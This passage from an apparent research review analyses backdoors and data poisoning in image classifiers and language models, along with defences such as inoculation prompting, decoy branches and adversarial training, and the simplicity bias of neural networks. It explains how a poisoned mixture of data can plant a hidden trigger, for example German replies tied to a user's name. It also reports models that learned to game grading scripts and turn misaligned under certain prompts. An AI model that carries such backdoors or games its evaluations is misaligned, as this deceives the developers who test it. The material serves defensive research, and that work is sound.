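A developer can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the bad behaviour in the untrained model. In four cases, this strength correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The check failed in a fifth case, where the model had too little training to follow instructions. Wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made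 the instruction far less effective. Longer training also seemed to weaken the protection in some settings, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

### What the instruction leaves behind

The model may still have learned the behaviour and tied it to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form could have the same effect, even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model itself had written the training answers, or when the answers included reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

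Diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. The researchers tested the trained models on general questions, with and without a prompt asking for the answer as Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
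| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Another mixture contained recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The good examples rule out "always behave badly", and the shortest rule left is "behave badly when the prompt looks like the bad examples". This rule is a backdoor, even though no adversary chose the trigger. A model with this backdoor is still better than one that misbehaves everywhere, and Dubiński and colleagues note that these methods also lower the rate of bad behaviour when the cues are present. But a developer who tests only with ordinary questions will wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

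### A decoy that learns the trigger

A developer who can't describe the bad behaviour can use the network's preference for simplicity to find it. Networks usually learn a trigger sooner than they learn what a cat looks like, because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image. A 2021 method called Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this difference in speed to separate suspected poison from the rest of the data. But some examples are always the quickest to learn, even in a clean data set, so the method can flag harmless ones.

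Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small side branch as a decoy for the trigger. It runs from the image to the network's final layer, bypassing the main network. Both branches train on the poisoned data. If the decoy has already accounted for the poisoned labels, training puts less pressure on the main network to learn an exception for them. The developer deletes the side branch afterwards. This method changes the network during training as well as what the main part learns from, but it doesn't weaken the main part's preference for simplicity.

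In the first few passes through the data, the decoy learned the trigger faster than the main network and learned less about the objects. But the main network caught up, and with the decoy as the only defense, triggers still worked 90.8% of the time on average across five attacks.

The full method therefore gives more weight in the joint prediction to whichever branch is less certain about an image, so that the main network can learn easy, clean images that the decoy learned first. This weighting alone would also expose the main network to the poisoned images, so two penalties push the branches towards different features and different answers. Two more keep the decoy learning in the direction it took early in training and keep the main network away from that direction. With the weighting and all four penalties, the triggers' average success rate fell to 0.48%. Removing any one of the penalties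 left the defence vulnerable to at least two of the five attacks.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the trigger's success rate. The adversary poisoned 10% of the training images in every row except the first.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoy branch |
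|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 91.2%, none | 70.4%, none | 90.4%, none |
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 90.5%, 99.9% | 86.1%, 3.0% | 89.9%, 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 90.3%, 98.6% | 85.3%, 16.2% | 89.1%, 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, average of five attacks | 75.2%, 96.2% | 62.5%, 39.3% | 74.4%, 0.0% |

The first row matters most to someone who doesn't know whether their data are poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy on an untouched data set by about 21 percentage points, while the decoy lowered it by less than one. Training took 1,332 seconds instead of 1,052.

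An adversary who knows about the decoy can try to design triggers that the decoy learns slowly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried this by optimising triggers against a copy of the network. The triggers worked on the copy, but their success rate fell to 0.01% when the researchers trained a new network with the defence. Triggers tuned to one network's starting parameters apparently don't work well on a network with different ones. The researchers expect triggers with richer meaning to be harder to defend against, because a shallow branch may not be able to capture them.

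The decoy is also designed for backdoors, where only some of the images carry the planted pattern. In an availability attack, nearly every image carries a pattern and every label is correct. Penalizing the main network for agreeing with the decoy would then push it away from the correct labels, so the method would probably need changes before it could help against these attacks.

### Training on the worst nearby image

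Adversarial training suits availability attacks better, and a short argument shows why. Suppose the adversary has moved each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps and left the label correct. The original image then lies within 8 steps of the published one. Adversarial training considers all the images within 8 steps of the published one and tries to reduce the largest loss among them. The original is one of those images, so

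loss on the original image ≤ largest loss within 8 steps of the published image

A network that brings the right-hand side down must also do well on the original images, whatever pattern the adversary added and however easy that pattern was to learn. The developer doesn't need to find the pattern or know how the adversary computed it.

The bound explains why adversarial training worked against faint patterns in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues but failed against the one-pixel attack. A large change to one pixel puts the original image outside the region that the training searches. The bound doesn't help against an ordinary backdoor either, because the poisoned label is wrong for the original image, so the bound only guarantees a low loss on a wrong label. In practice, training also only approximates the worst nearby image and can't always make the loss on that image small.

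### Whether a trigger differs from any other feature

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about what the adversary planted. Adversarial training assumes that the alteration is small, the decoy method assumes that a simple branch will learn the alteration first, and inoculation prompting assumes that someone can describe the alteration's effect. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some such assumption is unavoidable, because nothing in the data alone distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

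Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pictures were unusual but plausible, and their original label, "cat", was still correct. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. An adversary may not need to change the data at all. With the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the network's answer to "tennis ball", and other researchers found that deer antlers work in the same way on CIFAR-10. A defence that removes every feature able to change an answer would have to remove tennis balls and antlers too.

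Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by their assumptions, and an adversary can get past a defence by violating its assumption. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal features, but an adversary can design examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones, but correctly labelled examples with a trigger needn't do so. A fourth relies on features so common in the clean data that an adversary couldn't have planted them. This permits guarantees, but a model also needs features that occur in only a few examples.

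Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data set. They measure strength by counting examples. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on inputs with a given feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. To see what this looks like for a trigger, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, and compared models that had seen different numbers of squares. Their detection method looks for the examples that share the strongest feature and removes them.

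The assumption is harder to evade than the others because it concerns what makes an attack succeed. An adversary can weaken the trigger to avoid detection, but then each poisoned example has less effect. And if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

This is a sensible choice, but it doesn't identify who put the feature there. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong natural feature, since a few more pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed. On a data set without a backdoor, the strongest feature may be a natural one like this, and removing it would deprive the model of knowledge that somebody wants it to have. The decoy has the same problem in a milder form. Its small loss of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 suggests that the problem is manageable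 for ten kinds of everyday object, but few useful features there are both rare and simple, while language has many.

### When clean data completes the attack

Khaddaj's argument concerns finding the bad examples. An experiment from November 2026 casts doubt on something more basic, the idea that adding good examples can't make matters worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that did almost nothing by themselves and created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data. (The name refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.)

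In their main experiment, they told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all plain lists of numbers with no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated text, but training a fresh copy on these poisoned lists had no visible effect. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on both sets answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

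Another experiment is directly relevant to inoculation prompting. In the poisoned examples, an assistant gamed the grading of small tasks, with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks with a normal prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, normal prompt |
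|---|---|---|
| Poisoned only | 6.7% | close to the untrained model |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model's rate under the inoculation prompt was 4.3%. The rise from about 7% to 16% is modest, and it is based on the highest rate that each of three training runs reached. But the questions had nothing to do with grading, and the model had been prompted only to pass a test, not to be malicious in general. The type of clean data also mattered. When maths problems replaced the matching tasks, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone.

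Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that has two inputs, the task and the trigger. The learner has to divide the credit for the trait between them. Call the task's share t and the trigger's share g. When the clean examples match the poisoned ones perfectly, the learner in effect minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c)t² + c·g²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is small when t and g add to 1, since every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger and comes from a model with the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push t towards zero. The constants a and c come from a penalty on changing the model, which acts as a preference for simplicity. The researchers assume a is much smaller than c because the task takes up most of the prompt and the whole answer, while the trigger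 is a single name. A slight change in how the model treats the task is therefore enough to fit the data.

At the minimum, (a + n_c)t equals c·g. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and no clean data, the trigger gets one thirtieth as much credit as the task. With 100,000 clean examples, it gets about 67 times as much. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

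In an ordinary conversation the name Michael appears but the number task doesn't, so g is also the share of the trait that the model shows. With 5,000 poisoned examples, g rises from about 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. This is close to the measured 72.0%, but the constants are only illustrative, so the match doesn't test the formula. Under the formula, the attack also needs a minimum amount of poison, because with 100 poisoned examples g can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds. Multiplying n_c by a number between 0 and 1 accounts for clean data that match the poison less well. Entirely unrelated data have no effect.

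The preference for simplicity therefore protected the model at first. It led the model to a simple but false explanation, that the trait belongs to number lists, which did no harm in conversation. The clean data ruled out this explanation and left the adversary's in place. When there is no adversary, exceptions such as a duck on a lawn help a learner give up a false shortcut in the same way.

The regression model can't explain why one of the two language models learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone, given 50,000 or more of them. Souly and colleagues also found that the amount of clean data made little difference to their attack. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data built for the purpose, and haven't tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. They did find the effect in an image classifier, which learned a backdoor from 500 mislabelled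 digits with a white patch. Without added clean data, the patch made the classifier read other digits as a 7 in 9.8% of cases. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch.

### Checking data sets one at a time

Developers often combine data from several sources, and Clarke and colleagues show that checking each source before adding it can miss a backdoor. Reading the German-speaking model's number lists would reveal nothing, because they contain only numbers, and neither would training a trial model on those lists alone. The second data set is clean and would pass any test. The backdoor exists only in the combination, so nobody can certify either set as safe without knowing what the developer will mix it with.

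A developer only has to test the mixture they intend to use, not every possible combination, but they have to test it with the right prompts. The German-speaking model used German only with Michael, and the misaligned one looked normal under a normal prompt. A useful test would put whatever is peculiar to each source, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, into questions unrelated to the training task. To check one source alone, the developer could first mix it with similar examples that lack its peculiarities, since a later mixture might provide the same contrast.

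The peculiarities can also be removed. When the researchers removed the names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest standardising templates and deleting source tags before mixing data, though they haven't tested this as a defence. By the same reasoning, it would be better in inoculation prompting to add the instruction to both good and bad examples, so that it doesn't mark out the bad ones. Wichers and colleagues found that adding such instructions to clean data did not significantly reduce task performance, although one model became worse at following instructions.

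## Whether the planted pattern is simpler than the truth or an exception to it

A developer who can't fully clean the training data still has to decide how strongly the model should prefer simple rules. People who want to weaken this preference are mostly worried about planted shortcuts, which replace the true rule with a shorter one, while those who want to strengthen it are worried about triggers, which add an exception to the true rule. The developer can use description lengths to calculate when each attack succeeds and how the strength of the preference affects it.

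### How the best rule changes with the amount of data

Marty and colleagues divide the description length into a fixed part and a part that grows with the data. Their ideal learner picks the hypothesis h that minimises

L(h) + N · d(h)

L(h) is again the length of the hypothesis, and N is the number of training examples. The average misfit, d(h), is the number of extra bits per label it takes to encode the labels using h instead of the true probabilities. As in the waterbird example, a longer but more accurate rule takes fewer bits in total once N is large enough.

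In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each image belonged to one of two hidden groups. In one group, digits of 5 or more were red and lower digits were green. In the other group, the colours were reversed.

In one set-up, three quarters of the images came from the same group, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. By the formula, encoding a label takes about 0.81 bits under the colour rule and none under the shape rule. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

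In another set-up, the groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. Each image carried a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 patterns that belonged to its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out what the colours meant and predict even the flipped labels, saving about 0.61 bits per label. The networks relied on shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data, and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The watermark rule is more accurate on images like the training ones, but fails when the watermarks are unfamiliar.

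The shape rule is therefore the best choice only within a range of data sizes, where there is enough data to make colour too inaccurate but not enough to make memorising watermarks worthwhile. Marty and colleagues found the two ends of this range in separate set-ups, so they didn't show the whole range in a single data set.

The researchers estimated the length of a rule like "use the digit's shape" by training networks. They shuffled every other feature, trained on increasingly large samples, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had finished learning. By this measure, a rule is short if a network can learn it from few examples. The predicted switching points closely matched the observed ones, which shows that how easily networks learn each feature *alone* predicts which one they will use when they have both.

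### How the strength of the preference affects each attack

Marty and colleagues don't include a bias strength in their formula. If the learner multiplies L(h) by λ, we can find a threshold for each attack by comparing two hypotheses.

Take a shortcut that has some exceptions. The true rule costs more because of its extra length, and the shortcut costs more because of its misfit on the data. The learner prefers the true rule once

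N > λ · (extra length of the true rule) / (shortcut's misfit per example)

Suppose the true rule is 5,000 bits longer than the shortcut, and the shortcut's misfit is 0.05 bits per example, or about one mistake in 180 examples. With λ = 1, the learner needs more than 100,000 examples to give up the shortcut.

For a trigger, the comparison is between the true rule alone and the true rule plus the exception. The exception adds length but makes the poisoned labels cheaper to encode. The learner adopts it once

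number of poisoned examples > λ · (length of the trigger rule) / (bits saved per poisoned example)

Suppose the trigger rule takes 300 bits and saves 6 bits on each poisoned example, because the true rule gives the adversary's label a probability of only 1/64. With λ = 1, the adversary needs more than 50 poisoned examples. The size of the corpus doesn't matter, since clean examples cost the same with or without the exception. This fits the nearly constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for models of very different sizes. (There must still be enough clean data to rule out a simpler reading in which the bad behaviour has nothing to do with the trigger, as the experiments of Clarke and colleagues showed.)

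Both thresholds are proportional to λ:

| Bias strength λ | Examples needed to give up the shortcut | Poisoned examples needed to plant the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

Doubling λ, the weight the learner puts on simplicity, doubles the number of poisoned examples an adversary needs to plant a trigger, but it also doubles the data the learner needs to escape an imperfect shortcut. People who want to strengthen the preference for simplicity are therefore right about triggers, but imperfect shortcuts are a good reason to weaken it, as others propose.

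Sometimes one value of λ can deal with both the shortcut and the trigger. Suppose a data set has 150,000 examples, 60 of them poisoned, and the trigger rule adds the same length whichever other rule the learner uses. The learner gives up the shortcut if λ is below 1.5 and ignores the trigger if λ is above 1.2, so any value in between works. If the adversary adds 30 more poisoned examples, the learner ignores the trigger only if λ is above 1.8, so no value works. A developer who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned can't tell whether a working value exists.

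More honest data help because they let the learner give up the shortcut even with a larger λ. There is a separate argument for raising λ as the data grow. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied nearly the same learner on honest but noisy data and calculated its worst-case error across all data sources and all languages for describing rules. If a short rule exists that is wrong 10% of the time, the worst-case error is about 28% for λ = 1 and 48% for λ = 0.5, however much data the learner has. If λ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, the error falls to 10%. If λ grows as fast as the number of examples, with a large enough multiplier, the learner can end up doing no better than random guessing.

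Suppose λ follows a square-root schedule, √N/100, with the same invented numbers. With 4 million examples, λ is 20, the learner gives up the shortcut after 2 million, and the adversary needs 1,000 poisoned examples. With 400 million examples, λ is 200, the learner gives up the shortcut after 20 million, and the adversary needs 10,000. The adversary now needs more poisoned examples as the corpus grows, although they make up a smaller share of it. But a true exception of the same length would also need 10,000 examples in the larger corpus, so the learner would miss many rare facts. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays flat as the corpus grows, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't raise λ in this way.

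Shortening the true rule for the particular learner also lowers the shortcut threshold, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the rule. If pretraining cut the extra length from 5,000 bits to 500, the learner would stop using the shortcut after 10,000 examples at λ = 1. It could then use a λ of 10, which would raise the trigger threshold to 500. But pretraining might also shorten the trigger rule if the model has already learned the behaviour the adversary wants.

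### When the shortcut has no exceptions

If the shortcut fits every training example perfectly, no amount of data will make the learner prefer the true rule. As in the waterbird example without exceptions, the learner chooses the shortcut whenever λ is above zero, and when λ is zero it is undecided among all the rules that fit. As λ shrinks towards zero, the learner in Zhu and Srebro's analysis chooses the shortest rule that makes no errors, which in this case is the shortcut.

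Trained networks show a similar preference. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes experiments in which several cues predicted the training labels equally well. The networks favoured some cues over others, such as colour over orientation, and parameter settings that relied on the simple cues took up far more of the parameter space. In photographs of faces, ethnicity was a more convenient cue than age, which shows that the simplest rule can be objectionable even if nobody planted it.

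An availability attack on a whole data set is a case of this kind. The formula may also explain why poisoning half of the data did so little in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The clean images lack the planted pattern, so it gives no information about their labels. With ten classes, each of those labels takes about 3.3 bits to encode, so the pattern's misfit averages about 1.7 bits per image over the whole set. If the true rule is 5,000 bits longer than the pattern, it gives the shorter total description after about 3,000 images, and the data set had 50,000.

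The adversary's control over the data therefore matters more than the exact value of λ. An adversary who supplies the whole data set can plant a perfect shortcut, and changing the strength of the preference then doesn't help. If the adversary can only add a few hundred documents to a huge corpus, they can't remove the exceptions to a shortcut, so a trigger is the more promising attack. A stronger preference makes that attack harder.

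### Why a trigger can be quick to learn and still need spare capacity

Networks often learn a backdoor's trigger before the main task, which suggests that the trigger is simpler to learn. This seems to conflict with Manoj and Blum's proof that a backdoor needs spare capacity, which suggests that the backdoor makes the learner's hypothesis more complex.

The evidence that networks learn planted patterns quickly goes back to *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images each time. In every case, the network's loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The decoy branch of Zhu, Wang and colleagues relies on the same difference in speed.

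Both findings can be true. The network can learn the trigger rule quickly because that rule is much shorter than the rule for recognising objects, but it needs spare capacity because it has to store both rules. If recognising objects takes 5,000 bits and the trigger rule takes 300, the network can learn the trigger first and still end up with a hypothesis of 5,300 bits, so it needs spare capacity for the extra 300.

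The same numbers suggest that a network won't always learn the trigger first. Suppose training first picks up whatever rule saves the most bits for its length, which is only a rough picture of how networks learn. At the start, every label takes about 3.3 bits to encode. With 45,000 clean images, the rule for objects can save about 30 bits per bit of its length. With 5,000 poisoned images, the trigger rule can save about 55, so the network learns it first. With only 50 poisoned images, the trigger rule saves about half a bit per bit of its length. It becomes worth considering only after the network has learned to recognise objects, when each poisoned label takes 6 bits to encode because the object rule predicts a different one. Near the threshold, then, the network should learn the trigger last, if it learns it at all.

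Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster when they poisoned more of the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also found that networks learned poisoned examples quickly in most cases, especially with more poison and stronger triggers. When the trigger was a simple patch, poisoned examples could be slower to learn than clean ones, but the network still learned the backdoor.

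Defences that look for whatever the network learns first have the best chance of working when the adversary uses far more poison than necessary. Li, Koren and colleagues note that some strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, which is one reason they didn't just discard the examples with the lowest early loss. A careful adversary would use barely enough poison for the attack to work, because speed of learning reveals the least there.

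### Where real networks depart from the model

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contains the closest test of the trigger threshold. The backdoor was meant to work only when a prompt contained all of several chosen strings, and Kaneko varied the number of strings from one to ten. Each extra string makes the trigger rule longer, and the adversary needed more examples for longer rules, as expected. Kaneko tried only six sample sizes, each about three times the one before, so the results can't show whether the number of examples needed rises in proportion to the rule's length.

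Another of Kaneko's experiments shows that a short rule can be impossible to learn in practice. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, it multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The 16 secret weights take only 160 bits to write down. About half of all lists are triggers, so each label takes one bit to record without the rule. An ideal learner would adopt the rule after a few hundred examples because it would save more bits than it takes to write down.

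Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on up to 10,000 triggers, along with lists that weren't triggers. The models correctly classified 86% to 94% of new lists under the easy rule and 50% to 51% under the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 82% to 87% of the training lists under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule.

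For a network, then, a rule's relevant length is closer to how hard the rule is to learn than to how many bits it takes to write down. Marty and colleagues' measure takes this into account, and would presumably give the hard rule an enormous length. Kaneko concludes that a defender who can inspect the model and has as many labelled examples as the adversary used can reconstruct any trigger rule that poisoning can plant, because planting a rule through labels is itself a way of learning it. Representative examples of an unknown trigger may be hard to get, however.

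Networks can also keep a shortcut by memorising its exceptions. In the invented example, the shortcut makes one mistake in 180 examples, and its misfit is about 9 bits per mistake. If a network can memorise an exception using the equivalent of 3 bits, it needs three times as many examples before the true rule gives the shorter total description. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making networks much larger than necessary could increase their errors on groups that contradict a shortcut, even while average accuracy improved. They attribute this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. Discarding some of the examples that agreed with the shortcut helped these large networks, but giving more weight to the exceptions didn't. More spare capacity can therefore make an imperfect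 shortcut more persistent, which the two thresholds don't predict.

Length and accuracy also don't measure how easily a network can pick up a feature from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied this property, called availability, separately from how well the feature predicts the label. Deep networks relied on highly available features more than a statistically ideal classifier would, sometimes at the expense of more predictive ones. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a case in which the shortcut and a perfect feature are both linear, so the shortcut isn't simpler in the usual sense. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the shortcut. The paper attributes this to training favouring large margins, or wide gaps between the examples and the decision boundary.

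Real networks seem to keep a shortcut after learning the true rule, whereas a learner that minimises description length would drop it. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on bit strings with a simple, unreliable feature and a more complex feature that always predicted the label. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the complex feature perfectly, even when the simple one agreed with it 99% of the time, but the simple feature slowed them down. Separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and those for the simple feature remained after the network had learned the complex one. In some tasks, the network learned both features at the same time, and Qiu and colleagues give an example in which methods that rely on early learning of the shortcut fail completely.

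The order of the training examples also matters. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate learning steps on them. The formula doesn't account for this, because in it a poisoned example saves the same number of bits wherever it appears.

### An experiment that would test both thresholds

Existing studies have tested only parts of this account. Cinà and colleagues varied λ and found that models learned triggers more slowly under a stronger penalty, but they didn't include a competing shortcut. Marty and colleagues included a shortcut but kept the training settings fixed. An obvious next step would be to put a shortcut and a trigger in the same data and vary the strength of the learner's preference for simplicity.

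A researcher could start with the coloured digits, making colour predict the label in all but a small share of the images, then adding a white patch and a false label to a few others. For each strength of the preference for simplicity, they could measure how many images the network needs to switch from colour to shape, and how many poisoned images it needs to learn the patch. They should spread the poisoned images evenly through training and include matching clean ones.

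Several methods could change how strongly a learner prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues used a wider range of starting parameters, and Teney and colleagues redesigned the response curves. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes multiplying the input to each response curve by a constant, which changes the preference without changing the size of the weights. A penalty on the weights could instead push the learner towards simpler functions.

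The value of λ is unknown in all of these settings, but the experiment can be run without it. If a setting doubles the number of images it takes for the network to stop relying on colour, it should also double the number of poisoned images needed to plant the patch. That second number should stay about the same as the researcher adds clean data. When the number of poisoned images is close to it, the network should learn the digits first and the patch later.

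It would be most useful if the first prediction failed. A new response curve, for instance, may make some complex rules easier to learn without making exceptions easier to learn. If a setting reduced the data needed to escape the shortcut and raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the trigger, a developer could have both protections. It would then be a mistake to describe the preference by a single number λ, and researchers could look for settings that discourage exceptions without discouraging complex rules in general.

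## Whether resisting altered inputs takes a more complex model

Planting a shortcut or a trigger requires access to the training data. An adversary without that access can instead alter the model's inputs once it is in use. With a copy of an image classifier, they can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect its answer, then adjust every pixel's value slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the model. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect.

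Language models have the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a competition in which entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems, and calls adversarial training a "standard but flawed defense".

If resisting altered inputs takes a more complex rule, that is a reason to weaken the preference for simplicity. Researchers have found evidence on both sides, but they don't all mean the same thing by "complex".

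### A simple rule that only chosen noise can break

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which every simple classifier is either inaccurate or vulnerable to altered inputs. Each input is a long list of 1s and −1s, and the label is 1 or −1. Each number in the list has a 51% chance of matching the label. The simple classifiers are linear and output the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers.

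Suppose the list has 40,000 numbers and all the weights are 1. The total averages about 800 when the label is 1 and −800 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of about 200. Its sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. If we change each number by a random amount of up to 0.5, the changes mostly cancel, and the error rate rises to only about 6 in 100,000. But an adversary who moves every number by 0.5 in the wrong direction shifts the total by 20,000, which makes the classifier practically always wrong.

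Other weights don't solve the problem, because the adversary can push each number against its weight and always shift the total by at least 25 times its average distance from zero. A classifier that uses only one number withstands this, because a change of 0.5 can't turn 1 into −1, but it is right only 51% of the time. With three numbers, accuracy rises to 51.5% on unaltered inputs but falls to 13% under attack, since all three have to match the label. Nakkiran proves a trade-off of this kind for all linear classifiers whose weights are 0 or 1.

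A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each number to 1 or −1 before adding them. Rounding undoes the adversary's changes, so the classifier is equally accurate with or without an attack.

In Nakkiran's second construction, resisting the adversary takes far more computation than classifying unaltered inputs. One number in the input reveals the label, but so faintly that the adversary can erase it. Nakkiran calls this number an "easy but fragile" feature. The rest of the input also determines the label, but the computation needed to work it out grows exponentially with the length of the input.

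A learner that prefers short hypotheses will choose the fragile rule in both constructions. Rounding changes nothing on unaltered data, so the longer, robust rule saves no bits in describing that data. The fragile rule makes no errors there, so a learner with a somewhat weaker preference for short hypotheses would still choose it. Adversarial training would make the learner give up the fragile rule, because it adds altered examples that the rule gets wrong. The learner could then keep its preference for simplicity, provided that it can represent the robust rule.

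The constructions prove that resisting altered inputs can require a more complex classifier, but not that it does for photographs. Nakkiran lists other possible explanations for fragile models, such as robust rules needing more data or computation to learn.

### What counts as simple

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, seem to have found the opposite. They used adversarial training to teach networks to recognise one class of CIFAR-10 picture, such as dogs. Some networks had only two labels, "dog" and "other", while others had up to ten. An attack counted as successful only if it moved a picture into or out of the chosen class, so the extra labels didn't give the adversary more ways to succeed. Networks with fewer labels were harder to fool, on average, over 20 random orderings of the classes.

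The researchers then combined ten two-label networks into one ten-class classifier. Under a standard attack, it was 63.6% accurate, compared with 61.7% for an ordinary ten-class network. With a smaller network design, the combined classifier was 55.5% accurate and the ordinary network 47.5%.

This doesn't contradict Nakkiran, because "simple" here means having fewer possible answers. The two-label networks had essentially the same design as the others, and the researchers didn't measure how complex a function each had learned. The combined classifier also has about ten times as many parameters as the ordinary one. Qian and colleagues say it does better because an alteration that fools one of its ten networks seldom fools another.

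*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between a complex boundary and a complex class of hypotheses. For example, one class of points might form clusters centred on (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on, and the other might form clusters centred on (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on. A straight line can separate the two classes, but it has to pass within about 0.35 of some of the centres. Another rule rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number, adds them and checks whether the sum is even. Its boundary is a checkerboard that stays 0.5 away from every centre, so an adversary has to move a point further to change the answer.

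The checkerboard looks much more complex than the line, but it comes from a class of rules with a VC dimension one lower than that of straight lines, and it is short to state. A robust classifier may therefore need a complicated boundary but not a rich class of rules or a long hypothesis. The proven difference is small, since the theorem guarantees only that an adversary can fool the straight line on at least 0.05% of inputs. But in experiments on artificial data, ordinary training also gave networks boundaries too simple to be robust, and adversarial training gave them more complex ones.

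The two teams got conflicting results on detailed labels. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader categories. This network resisted attacks better than one trained on the broad categories. Qian and colleagues, however, found that extra labels made their networks easier to fool. The results may differ because Qian and colleagues used adversarial training and Sanyal and colleagues used ordinary training.

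### Memorised mistakes

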